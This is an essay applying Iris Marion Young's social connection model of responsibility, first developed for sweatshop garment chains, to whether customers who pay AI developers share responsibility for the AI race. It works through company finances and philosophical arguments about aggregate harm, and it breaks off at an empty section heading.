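# Iris Marion Young's social connection model of responsibility and the customers who fund the AI race

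## What is the social connection model of responsibility?

The social connection model of responsibility is a theory in political philosophy about who ought to put an injustice right when no single wrongdoer caused it. Iris Marion Young, a political theorist at the University of Chicago, developed it in lectures and articles from 2003 onwards. Her central claim is that everyone whose actions contribute to a process that produces injustice shares a responsibility to change that process, even if they meant no harm and broke no rule. She worked out the theory using the example of the clothing trade, where contributors include ordinary shoppers. A similar question of responsibility now arises for the customers of artificial intelligence companies, whose payments help sustain a race to build ever more powerful systems.

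Young (2005) presented a shortened version of the theory, *Responsibility and Global Justice*, to a congress on law and philosophy. The full article of the same name (Young, 2006) added guidance on how participants should reason about what to do. Her unfinished book, *Responsibility for Justice*, came out in 2011, five years after her death. Her husband wrote in the preface that, apart from minor edits, the text was as she left it in 2005. But Risse (2011), in a review also titled *Responsibility for Justice*, pointed to a sentence about the financial collapse of 2008, so someone else wrote at least one passage. This matters little here, since the core of the model is in the articles that Young published herself.

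Young developed the model in response to a problem raised by the campaign against sweatshops, small factories where people work very long hours in bad conditions for very low pay. From the mid-1990s, campaigners in the United States and Europe handed out leaflets at Gap, Nike and Disney stores, describing how workers had made the clothes inside and asking shoppers to take responsibility for it. Students made the same demand of universities that sold sportswear with their names on it. In the academic year 1999–2000 they held rallies on hundreds of campuses, occupied administration buildings and went on hunger strike. Many of the people they addressed thought the demand absurd. In *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice*, Young (2004) presents the strongest version of their reply, which is that people who work and study in Chicago have no connection to workers in Bangkok, Manila or Tegucigalpa,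 did not cause their plight and do not control the factories. On this view, any blame belongs to the owners and managers who lock the doors and forbid bathroom breaks.

Young thought this reply was correct as far as it went, since a shopper who buys a shirt breaks no rule and injures nobody directly. But the campaign had more success than one would expect if the reply were the whole truth. In April 2003, for example, Milwaukee's city council voted unanimously to require that clothing for city staff come from manufacturers that met several labour-rights conditions. Young wrote in her 2011 book that the campaigners' claims "seem to have struck a chord with many individuals and institutions" (quoted in Gunnemyr 2020, *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*). She explained this by distinguishing two senses of "responsible". Shoppers who thought they were being accused of wrongdoing had good reason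 to reject the claim, but she thought those who half agreed had recognised a second sense, in which a person can be responsible for helping to change a situation without being at fault for it. Their half-agreement is weak evidence on its own, since sympathy or embarrassment could also produce it, and Young's case rests more on how the clothing trade works.

### The garment chain

Big retailers in North America and Europe rarely own the factories that make their clothes. Young traces one order from the American department store J.C. Penney, using research by Kimberly Elliott and Richard Freeman. The store buys finished garments from an American importer, Renzo. Renzo passes the store's specifications to an exporter in the Philippines, Robillard Resources, which hires a local clothing contractor. The contractor organises a series of subcontracting factories, which send some of the work to people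 sewing at home. In all, J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Nordstrom had more than 50,000 contractors and subcontractors, and Disney licensed products in over 30,000 factories.

Most of the workers at the far end of the supply chain are women, some only 13 or 14 years old. In busy seasons they work 10 to 16 hours a day, often in hot rooms with blocked exits and no clean drinking water. Those who try to form a union risk being fired, beaten and in some cases killed. Their wages are often less than 6% of the retail price. Every layer of contracting between factory and shop adds to that price, and the large profits go to the owners of the well-known brands.

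The people at each layer can blame competition for poor conditions. Factory owners say they cannot raise wages or install ventilation because exporters would move their orders to a cheaper rival, and many of these owners do run close to insolvency. The exporters are under the same pressure from the brands. One obvious remedy is a legal minimum for wages and conditions, which would stop unscrupulous employers from undercutting decent ones. But governments of poor countries are also competing, for investment and foreign currency. To attract them, many have set up export processing zones, where factories are exempt from ordinary taxes and labour rules. These governments' inspectors have little money, and demands from the International Monetary Fund for lower public spending have reduced their funding further.

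Young accepted these pleas only in part. No competitive pressure excuses a sixteen-hour day or a beating, and rich states that fail to enforce their own labour laws have no excuse. But the pleas do establish that punishing one factory leaves the competitive pressure unchanged. She wrote that for each factory that shuts, two more are likely to open elsewhere.

Much of the chain also depends on people who do their jobs well. A retailer's spokeswoman issues statements of concern that direct attention to faraway subcontractors. A lawyer at the same company checks that its contracts comply with the law of every country involved, and a sales clerk flatters the customer who is trying on the clothes. Young thinks the problem is how the institutions assign tasks, since no one has the job of protecting a worker who tries to start a union.

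### Structural injustice

Young called a condition of this kind a structural injustice. Her book says it exists when social processes put large groups of people "under systematic threat of domination", or of losing the means to develop and exercise their capacities, while the same processes allow other people to dominate or give them a wide range of opportunities. Hardship from a drought does not meet this definition if no social process caused it. A process that leaves everybody equally badly off does not meet it either, because nobody gains power or opportunity from it.

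Young used "structure" to mean the rules, habits, resources and physical surroundings that earlier actions have left behind and that people now have to act within. People sustain structures by acting on them. Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, illustrates this with an invented character, Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her building to turn it into condominiums. She cannot afford the few apartments near her work, so she spends her savings on a down payment for a car and looks further out. After two months she finds a one-bedroom apartment forty-five minutes away, but the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent. She no longer has that much money and faces homelessness.

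No one in the story has done anything that existing norms forbid, and the letting agent even went out of his way to help. Well-paid professionals who like living in the city centre gave the developer a reason to convert the building, but none of them can say that their own purchase caused Sandy to lose her home. Sandy could perhaps have made better choices at some point. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a review essay on the book, explains that Young set this aside when judging whether there was an injustice, and asked instead whether anyone should be in such a vulnerable position.

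Domination is power over other people that nothing adequately checks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes it as unconstrained and unjust power to define other agents or to control the conditions in which they act. Philip Pettit and other philosophers hold the influential view that a person dominates others if he could interfere with them at will. On this view, a slaveholder who leaves his slaves alone still dominates them, and a supervisor who can dismiss a garment worker on a whim dominates her even while treating her well. Philosophers disagree about whether only agents can dominate people or whether markets and norms can too. Young's definition is compatible with either position, because it requires only that social processes expose some people to domination and put others in a position to exercise it.

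Deprivation covers more than a low income. In her 2003 lecture, Young tied justice to people's opportunities to develop and use their capacities for living a good life as they define it. A worker with no rest, no savings and no say over her hours has few such opportunities. Economists reply that sweatshop workers are often better off than they were in the villages they left. Young accepted that this may be true, and that higher wages for some workers may put others out of work. She answered that a normal wage too low to live on is a reason to stop accepting normal market conditions.

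### The liability model and its limits

The usual way of assigning responsibility comes from legal reasoning, and Young called it the liability model. It assigns responsibility for a harm to the identifiable person or organisation, such as a company, whose action caused it. An agent who acted voluntarily and with adequate knowledge is at fault and may deserve punishment or owe compensation. Coercion or excusable ignorance reduces or removes the agent's responsibility. Young also included strict liability in this model, as when owners must pay for damage that their property accidentally does to someone else's.

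Young did not want to get rid of blame, because a legal system that respects people as individuals cannot do without it. In the garment trade, owners who violate labour law should face punishment, and so should managers who harass their workers or hire thugs to beat them. Officials who allow these abuses deserve blame as well. In all these cases the wrongdoer deals fairly directly with the person wronged, and evidence can connect the act with the injury.

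Shoppers are not liable under the same test, because nobody can trace one purchase through thousands of suppliers to one worker's unpaid overtime. If liability were the only kind of responsibility, convicting some owners and managers would settle the matter, and the people who keep up the demand for cheap clothes would have nothing more to do. Young thought that blaming these distant participants is usually inappropriate, but so is letting them say that the harm has nothing to do with them.

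Young may draw too sharp a contrast between the liability model and her own. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* objects that she gives the liability model too narrow a test of causation, under which people are liable only if the harm would have been smaller or absent had they acted otherwise. Courts and legal theorists widely reject that test. If two people each light a fire big enough to burn down a house, and the fires join and destroy it, both are liable, although the house would have burned down if only one of them had lit a fire. A liability model with a broader test could reach the brands that demand ever lower costs from their suppliers, and perhaps their customers too. The objection weakens Young's claim that the campaigners' demand makes no sense without her second kind of responsibility, though it does not show that this kind of responsibility is unreal.

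### Five features of the social connection model

Young's alternative builds on an everyday use of the word "responsibility". When people say that a teacher or a citizen has responsibilities, they mean that the person ought to see to it that certain things go well, and they aren't accusing anyone. Young uses the word in this sense when she says that participants in an unjust process share "political responsibility". She took the term from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who tied this responsibility to membership of a political community, but Young tied it to taking part in the process that does the damage, and such processes cross borders. She used "political" to mean all the ways in which people persuade one another and organise to change their shared conditions, including government.

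This placed her between the view that obligations of justice hold only among people who share a state and the view that everyone owes the same to every human being. Young took this middle position from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argued that people have obligations to all those whose activity they take for granted when they act. Someone who hunts for a cheap sweatshirt is counting on others to sew it and on managers to keep costs down, and cannot consistently rely on these people while denying any connection with them. Gunnemyr states the resulting rule as the condition that an agent shares responsibility for challenging an unjust process if and only if the agent participates in it. Some critics object that this participation condition leaves out people who could help, and others that it includes people who should be excused.

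Young set out her model as five contrasts with liability. The first is that her model does not isolate culprits. When a court finds one suspect guilty, it usually clears the others by implication. In Young's model, even after the thugs who beat a union organiser and the manager who hired them are convicted, the company that markets the clothes and the people who buy them still share political responsibility for conditions in the factory.

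Young also uses the model to question background conditions. Punishment or compensation for a crime is meant to restore the normal conditions that the crime disrupted, but in the clothing trade the normal conditions are themselves the problem. The fashion calendar creates peak seasons with long shifts, brands typically give more money and attention to advertising than to workers' safety, and unemployment near the factories means that every bad job has several applicants. People who follow these conventions, mostly out of habit, help to sustain them.

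A robbery or an oil spill is over by the time anyone judges it, but structural injustice continues until somebody intervenes. Young's model therefore focuses mainly on what would change the process that produces the injustice. Demanding compensation from all contributors in proportion to their contribution would be pointless, since nobody can measure the proportions. People still need to study history to find out how the process works and where it might be changed.

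The responsibility is shared, in a sense that Young took from the philosopher Larry May. Each person individually bears part of it, even though no one can isolate each person's part in the outcome. This differs from corporate responsibility, since a corporation can be responsible for something even when none of its members is. A shopper therefore cannot assign her share of the responsibility to "consumers" in general.

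Finally, people can discharge this responsibility only through collective action. One shopper who refuses every suspect garment changes nothing in the factories. Young was also sceptical of solitary boycotts because people often use them to try to disconnect themselves from the injustice, which is nearly impossible in the modern economy. She concluded that buyers cannot shed the responsibility by withdrawing and can only take it up. They can do so by joining large organised boycotts or campaigns for new laws. Each person must judge which to join, because a responsibility in Young's sense, unlike a duty, sets an outcome to work towards without prescribing a particular act.

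In Young's model, victims share the responsibility too. Under the liability model, this would blame garment workers for their own exploitation and let everyone else off, but under Young's model it does neither. The workers have the strongest interest in change, and they know things about the factories that outsiders do not. Young cited research finding that employer-sponsored monitoring schemes often fail, or even do harm, when workers have no real part in them. Where the authorities suppress unions, workers need allies elsewhere to publicise their grievances, put pressure on those who block them and send money. In a talk reported by the Carnegie Council, Young added that paternalistic aid treats some people only as victims, and that help should take the form of solidarity.

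She also had a practical reason for separating responsibility from blame. People who feel accused look for excuses or someone else to blame, and in a long supply chain they will always find someone. This is a guess about psychology, and the sweatshop campaign offers some evidence against it. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* notes that blaming Nike seems to have made ordinary customers easier to mobilise.

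### Four parameters for deciding what to do

The model holds every participant in an unjust process responsible, and most people take part in many such processes at once through their jobs and shopping. One objection is therefore that it makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young refused to shrink the demands of justice just because they are overwhelming, but she agreed that nobody can work on every injustice. She held that widespread and lasting violations of basic rights should come before lesser wrongs. She also offered "parameters", which are considerations that help agents reason about their own part.

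Young's list changed over the years. In 2003 it was connection, power, privilege and interest, and in 2004 she left out interest. The 2006 article and the book list power, privilege, interest and collective ability. She probably dropped connection because everyone the model applies to already has it. At the talk reported by the Carnegie Council, Young described the final four as a way to "reason about where to put one's energies".

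Power is influence over the process that produces the injustice. Gap and Benetton contract directly with small manufacturers and are large enough to affect how these operate, so it makes sense to expect more of their executives than of a corner shop's owner. An agent with limited time should concentrate on the injustices it can influence most. Powerful companies often profit from the status quo, so people with less power can act on their own responsibility by putting pressure on those companies.

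Privilege means benefiting from the structure, whether or not one has power in it. Young's examples are North American students and European office workers who buy shirts or shoes made in sweatshops. They have almost no say in the trade, but they are much better off than the workers who make these goods. Young did not blame them, but she assigned them a special responsibility because they have more resources and could adapt to a changed industry without serious hardship.

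Interest is an agent's stake in changing the structure or in keeping it. Garment workers have the greatest stake in change, so Young gave them a responsibility of their own and argued in her 2003 lecture that people harmed by an injustice should have particular influence in movements against it. But the agents with the most power to transform a structure often gain the most from preserving it.

Collective ability is the capacity to draw on a group that already exists. Someone with neither power nor privilege may still belong to an organisation with members, meeting rooms and experience of acting together. In the student campaigns, a single student who objected to how a sweatshirt was made could do nothing, but student groups could press their university to join the Worker Rights Consortium, which monitors overseas clothing factories. A university buys and licenses enough clothing for manufacturers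 to take notice.

The same person or organisation often ranks high on one parameter and low on another. A seamstress has a great interest in change but very little power, while a large brand may have great power and little interest in change. Young meant the parameters as aids to judgement and gave no formula for weighing them against one another, so they cannot be used to calculate anyone's share of responsibility.

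The buyers of AI are the people, companies and public bodies that pay for AI models or for products built on them. They include a student with a monthly chatbot subscription, a software firm that pays each time its program calls a model, a hospital whose record system includes a model, and a ministry that buys access for its whole staff. Some pay a frontier developer directly, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Others pay an intermediary and may not know whose model they are using. The AI race is the competition among developers, and among states, that rewards building and releasing more capable AI sooner, to the detriment of safety. A developer that would rather spend longer on testing can argue, like the factory owner, that a less careful rival would take its customers.

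## How do customers' purchases feed the AI race?

Under Young's participation condition, buyers of AI share responsibility for the race only if their purchases help to sustain it. Developers say their customers' purchases do. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), described the company's growth as a flywheel in which investment in computing leads to better models, better models bring in more customers, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". Compute is the processing power of specialised chips, which developers need both to train new models and to run finished ones for customers.

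Friar supported this with figures for 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electricity it draws, grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts. Its annualised revenue, what it would earn in a year at its current pace, grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. These figures show that the two rose together, but not which caused the other to rise. Friar thinks that more computing would have brought in customers sooner, so computing partly drives sales. The companies' accounts are better evidence of where customers' money goes.

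### From a payment to the next model

When an insurer buys Claude, Anthropic's model, through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon takes a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic spends much of that money on computing, some of which it rents from Amazon. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three invest in Anthropic and compete with it, so a customer who buys Claude through Google is also paying one of Anthropic's rivals.

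*Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of revenue. The company's published figure combines the cost of developing new models with the cost of serving customers. In the first nine months of the year, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. Customers together were therefore covering all of the company's running costs, including its research.

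Customers' payments also help developers raise money from investors. Investors buy shares in a developer because they expect it to make profits later, and fast-growing sales are some of the best evidence that it will. Anthropic's chief financial officer said in a statement published by GIC, a Singaporean state fund that has invested in the company, that new funding would help it "serve the historic demand we are experiencing" and stay at the frontier of research. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

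### What the developers earn and owe

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. The company mainly blamed computing capacity bought on short-term contracts, which costs far more than capacity bought on long-term ones. It has committed to spending $895.4 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure. About half of that is due before 2031, and nearly all the rest between then and 2045.

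OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, so the available figures are those it gives investors and they pass on to reporters. Its revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) puts its operating loss at $10.9 billion, while a later article by the same reporter puts it at $13.5 billion. On either figure, customers covered less than half of OpenAI's operating costs, so it depends on investors much more than Anthropic does. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments for computing at $750 billion through 2030, but Radar Digital is a small technology site, so the figure deserves some caution.

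Businesses provide most of the money. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies, put their share of Anthropic's revenue at 80% in June. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that businesses' share of OpenAI's revenue passed half in the third quarter. Revenue is also concentrated among large customers. According to Sacra, 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September 2026 came from some 11,900 customers who each paid at least $100,000, and the rest came from about 40 million smaller customers. The average large customer paid roughly $2.2 million and the average small one roughly $230. These breakdowns sort customers by size or type of contract, so they give no separate figure for governments.

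Most American businesses still do not use AI. According to US Census Bureau figures cited by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) in *Unmitigated?*, 22% of businesses of all sizes use it. Among companies with 250 or more employees, the share rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August. Saeri and colleagues also searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Almost no companies mentioned the risk of developers and states racing at the expense of safety, which a panel of experts had ranked among the most severe, though a company may recognise a risk without publishing anything about it.

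### How rivals respond

A payment to one developer also puts pressure on the others. Many companies use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Sacra says they move work between the two whenever a new release does a task better. Each release therefore threatens a rival's income until the rival matches it. In February 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code, a software-writing agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself). OpenAI launched a competing tool in April and another in May.

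The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2026. Anthropic had pulled ahead in sales to businesses, and OpenAI responded with new models and lower prices. In July it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% (OpenAI, *Building abundant intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue then rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, while Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters.

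Some purchases help rivals more directly. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. According to Fried, some outside experts believe much of this revenue came from distillation, in which a developer asks a competitor's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

These reports are good evidence that customers reward developers for quickly releasing more capable and cheaper models. They are weaker evidence that customers make developers less careful, since none describes a company cutting safety tests short to win a contract. Revenue also pays for safety research. But a developer risks more by delaying a release for further testing when more of its customers are ready to switch.

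### Would investors pay anyway?

Some people who fear advanced AI see no harm in paying for a chatbot, because they think developers are not short of funds. If OpenAI needs another billion dollars, they argue, it can sell a billion dollars' worth of new shares, which dilutes the existing owners' stakes. On this view, a subscriber who pays $20 a month spares those owners a tiny amount of dilution but doesn't change which models OpenAI trains.

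This is close to the truth for one subscription at a time when investors are eager. *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*, Podcast Digest's summary of an interview, reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single private round in March 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion. Neither company will cancel a training run because it lost $20 a month, and whether so small a contribution can make anyone responsible is a separate question. The argument also works fairly well for Google, which can pay for its models out of one of the world's largest advertising businesses.

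It works much less well for all of a developer's customers together, because investors put in money expecting customers to pay later. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $80 billion in October 2026 and values the company at $1.5 trillion, about 19 times as much. If investors kept to that ratio, losing customers who spend $1 billion a year would lower the company's value by about $19 billion. The fall could be larger, since investors pay less for each dollar of sales when they expect slower growth. Anthropic could still sell shares after such a loss, but its owners would have to give up more of the company for each billion they raised, and at some point they would prefer to spend less.

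OpenAI's attempt to raise money in the autumn of 2026 is a partial test. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. By October investors had learned that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, some $20 billion less than they had previously heard. Sales had not collapsed. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) attributes the difference to how revenue was calculated. At the end of October OpenAI lowered its target to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). In early December it was struggling to raise even that, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026).

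The investors complained about OpenAI's opaque accounts and rapid spending. At the same time, AI companies' share prices were falling, investors feared new regulation after the American midterm elections, and Anthropic's share sale had just drawn in a great deal of money. So we cannot separate the effect of revenue from these other factors, and OpenAI may yet get its $20 billion. But the episode does refute the claim that investors will replace any sum on request. A company that covers less than half its costs from sales has particular reason to worry, because losing customers would alarm the investors it would need to replace their money.

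Anthropic is also counting on future customers to cover its spending commitments. About $447.5 billion falls due before 2031, or roughly $105 billion a year. At its third-quarter rate, its revenue would be $68 billion a year, and it also has salaries and other costs to pay. Customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion in future payments. Many pay by usage and can leave when they like, while Anthropic must make minimum payments for computing however little it uses. Fried describes an investment in the company as a bet that customers' spending will keep pace with these costs.

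These contracts also limit what customers could achieve quickly. Anthropic has to pay for the capacity whether or not anyone buys Claude, and if demand fell it could use the idle chips to train new models. A drop in sales would slow the race mainly by discouraging the next round of contracts. OpenAI says that it bases such investment decisions on factors including revenue, growth in use and commitments from business customers. It has an interest in sounding prudent, but a company losing this much money could hardly ignore its sales.

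The denial is therefore correct for a single subscriber but not for buyers as a group, at least where a developer depends on sales and on investors' hopes of more sales. That is enough for buying from such a developer to count as participation in Young's sense, since she never required one person's purchase to make a difference by itself.

### How the chain differs from the garment trade

It is much easier to trace an AI customer's money to the companies in the race than to connect a clothing shopper with a particular factory. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a subscriber to Claude or ChatGPT pays one of them directly. Even a purchase through a cloud company involves only one or two intermediaries, whereas a clothing shopper's money passes through many firms before any of it reaches a seamstress.

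AI is often harder to avoid than a brand of clothing. A shopper chooses a shirt and can read its label, but many people get AI as part of something else. Google can build its Gemini models into its search engine, office software, phones and browser. Deloitte, a consulting firm, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, most of whom presumably had no say in the purchase. A small firm may find that its accounting software now includes a model and costs more. That firm still contributes money, but it has made much less of a choice than a bank that signs a contract with Anthropic. Young's doubts about withdrawing from the clothing trade therefore apply more strongly to AI.

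The two chains differ most in when the harm occurs. By the time a shopper pays for a shirt, someone has already worked sixteen-hour days to make it. When a customer pays for an AI model, the gravest dangers lie in the more capable models that the payment helps to finance. In this respect, buying AI resembles investing in it. Present and future models are not fully separate, however, because developers use their current models to build the next ones. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. A clothing purchase also helps to pay for next season's orders, but those orders repeat an injury already visible in the factories. The AI buyer contributes to a danger that may never materialise, but that could harm the buyer too if it does.

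## Is a buyer responsible if one purchase changes nothing?

Cancelling one $20 subscription will not stop a training run, but in Young's model that does not excuse the subscriber. Under the participation condition, everyone who takes part in an unjust process shares responsibility for it, and no one else does. Young chose this test because, although nobody can trace the harm to particular purchases, it is "not difficult to identify persons who contribute" to the process. Shoppers can tell from their wardrobes that they take part in the clothing trade, and AI buyers can tell from their bank statements that they fund AI companies.

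Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, object that Young never explains what counts as contributing. She presumably means contributing causally, but she also accepts that most contributors make no difference to the outcome, so it is unclear what each of them causes. Finding out where a worldwide process begins and ends is also about as hard as tracing its effects. Gunnemyr gives the borderline example of a public employee whose salary comes partly from taxes on clothing companies. AI has borderline cases too, such as a saver whose pension fund holds Anthropic shares.

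This vagueness does little to excuse buyers, since someone who pays a developer for a model is a clear case. But it leaves Young without an answer to the subscriber who asks what point there would be in acting differently. The question matters because so many people can ask it. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo says that if an act makes no difference, its effects seem to give nobody a reason to avoid it, and when everyone acts accordingly, the bad outcome follows.

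### Three kinds of aggregate harm

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, divides cases like this into three kinds. All of them are aggregate harms, which come from many uncoordinated acts and are worse than the sum of the wrongs traceable to each. In a threshold case, each act adds to some quantity that does serious damage once it passes a certain level. Kahn's main example is climate change. Each car journey adds greenhouse gases, and if temperatures pass certain tipping points, some parts of the world may become uninhabitable.

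In an insignificant difference case, no particular number of contributions triggers the harm. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In a later version of it, a thousand people each turn a dial that slightly raises the electric current running through a victim. The victim cannot feel the effect of any one dial, yet ends up in great pain. Kahn thinks gentrification works the same way. No single affluent household prices the long-standing residents out of a district, and there is no particular number of arrivals at which it happens.

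In a compound case, the harm requires contributions of different kinds. Kahn imagines a lake into which twenty people release chemical A, thirty release chemical B and forty release chemical C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but any amount of all three together produces a gas that kills six people. Kahn also counts Young's example of single mothers at risk of homelessness as a compound case, because zoning decisions, landlords' policies and consumers' choices produce the risk only in combination.

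The AI race most resembles the lake. It takes money, chips, researchers, several rival developers and governments that let them carry on. Customers and investors each supply part of the money, so customers are like some of the people who release chemical A. The money also has thresholds, because a company either signs a data centre contract or does not. If one of the twenty people at the lake goes home, the other nineteen still release enough of chemical A to kill. Subscribers make the same point when they say OpenAI would get its money anyway.

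The race belongs in Kahn's scheme even though developers choose what to build, because no company produces the race by itself. The pressure to hurry comes from all the developers, together with the investors, states and customers who reward speed. Kahn leaves out the case of a terrorist who blows up a lecture hall. An administrator had to assign the room and a lecturer had to send the students in, but everyone can see who is responsible. A single company recklessly building a dangerous system would be closer to that case.

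Parfit suggested that when people together cause a harm, we should condemn only the smallest group that could have prevented it by acting differently. At the lake, that group is the twenty who release chemical A. In the AI race, it would presumably be the handful of frontier developers, and their tens of millions of customers would have done nothing wrong. Kahn rejects this rule because it protects nobody unless everyone in the group obeys it. One person who keeps releasing chemical A is enough to kill the six. The rule also seems unfair, since the twenty are connected to the deaths in much the same way as the other seventy. The first objection applies well to AI, because a single developer that refuses to stop gives the others a reason to continue.

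### What one subscription might add

Some arithmetic helps to show how much hangs on whether a purchase has any effect. The following is an illustration and not an estimate, since nobody knows how much revenue adds to the danger. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year. A subscriber who pays $20 a month contributes $240 of that, or about 3.5 billionths. Suppose that the whole $68 billion raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people by one percentage point. That amounts to 80 million expected deaths, meaning the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. If every dollar adds equally to the chance, the subscription's share is:

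240 ÷ 68,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.28 expected deaths

If expected deaths are the right measure, this is like exposing one person to a 28% risk of death. That risk falls to 2.8% if investors or other customers replace nine-tenths of any lost revenue, and it may be zero if the company does not respond to so small a loss. The result depends even more on the assumption that the revenue raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. If the increase were one in a million, the equivalent risk would be 28 in a million. The subscription could even reduce expected deaths, because revenue also pays for safety research, and a customer who leaves a careful developer may strengthen a careless one.

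In *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, MichaelDickens (2025), a Claude subscriber who donates to AI safety, tried to avoid estimating the chance of catastrophe. The calculation starts with how much a dollar of revenue adds to a developer's valuation and so to its spending, then compares this with what it might cost to cancel the harm of all such spending by funding safety work. The mean result was 87 cents in donations for each dollar of subscription, but the median was only 6 cents. The mean is much higher because there is a small chance that the harm is very large.

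Some of the inputs are already out of date. MichaelDickens assumed that AI companies would spend $66 billion in all of 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI together had operating costs of around $40 billion in the third quarter alone. MichaelDickens also admits to having "no clue" what it would cost to offset the harm. Neither calculation shows how bad a subscription is, but both make it hard to dismiss a contribution just because it is tiny.

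### Small chances of a large effect

A buyer who provides a share of the revenue does not automatically cause a share of the danger. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, warns against dividing an outcome equally among the people who contributed to it. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. If we credit each person with five lives, the fifth seems to have done well to join in, even if she could have saved someone else who then died. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, considers how things would have gone if the fifth person had acted differently.

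Kagan thinks that individual purchases often pass this stricter test. If a butcher orders a new crate of 25 factory-farmed chickens whenever customers have bought 25, most purchases make no difference to the number of chickens that farms raise. But a customer who does not know how many others will buy that day has a 1 in 25 chance of being in a group whose size is a multiple of 25. In that case, one fewer purchase would have spared 25 chickens. The expected effect of buying a chicken is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering, whatever the size of the crate.

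The reasoning carries over to AI if data centres are like crates. Suppose that Anthropic signs one more contract for each extra $1 billion in yearly revenue. A $240 subscription then has about a 1 in 4.2 million chance of triggering a contract. On the figures in the illustration, each contract would account for about 1.2 million expected deaths, so the subscription would again account for roughly 0.28 expected deaths.

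Kagan's argument needs thresholds, and he thinks they must exist even in the case of the dials. The victim says he is in no pain when nobody has turned a dial, and says he is in pain when all thousand people have turned theirs. If every setting felt exactly like the one before, his answer could never change, so at least one dial must make a difference he can feel. Philosophers dispute this proof, but the dispute matters less for customers' money than for pain, because signing a contract and starting a training run are events that either happen or do not.

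Buyers may know how close the butcher is to ordering another crate, which is a harder problem for the expected-effect argument. Kagan concedes that if a customer has proof that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, a 67th purchase does no harm, because the butcher will order two crates either way. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects the argument more broadly, because slack in the supply chain between shop and farm means that one purchase may have far less effect than the average. Anthropic also has plenty of slack, because it holds large cash reserves and must pay for its computing capacity whether or not one more customer buys.

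Managers are therefore very unlikely to respond immediately to one cancellation. But a million small losses would eventually add up to one they could not ignore, and no subscriber knows how close the next decision is. The expected effect of one cancellation is probably smaller than a proportional share, but there is little reason to think it is exactly zero.

In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky discusses another of Budolfson's arguments, this one about timing. If one driver stays at home, everyone else's emissions will still carry the atmosphere past the same tipping point a moment later. AI customers could make a similar argument. If $68 billion in revenue brought a dangerous model one year closer, a $240 subscription would bring it about a ninth of a second closer, and it hardly matters whether a catastrophe comes that much sooner.

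It does matter if someone may step in to prevent the catastrophe. Suppose governments will halt the most dangerous training, and the halt is equally likely to come at any moment in a ten-year period. The chance that it comes within that ninth of a second is about 1 in 2.8 billion. If a model finished just before the halt has a one in ten chance of killing 8 billion people, the expected loss is again 0.28 deaths. Nefsky similarly concedes that a single drive could matter to climate change if global emissions happened to peak exactly at a tipping point, though this seems extremely unlikely.

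### Helping without making a difference

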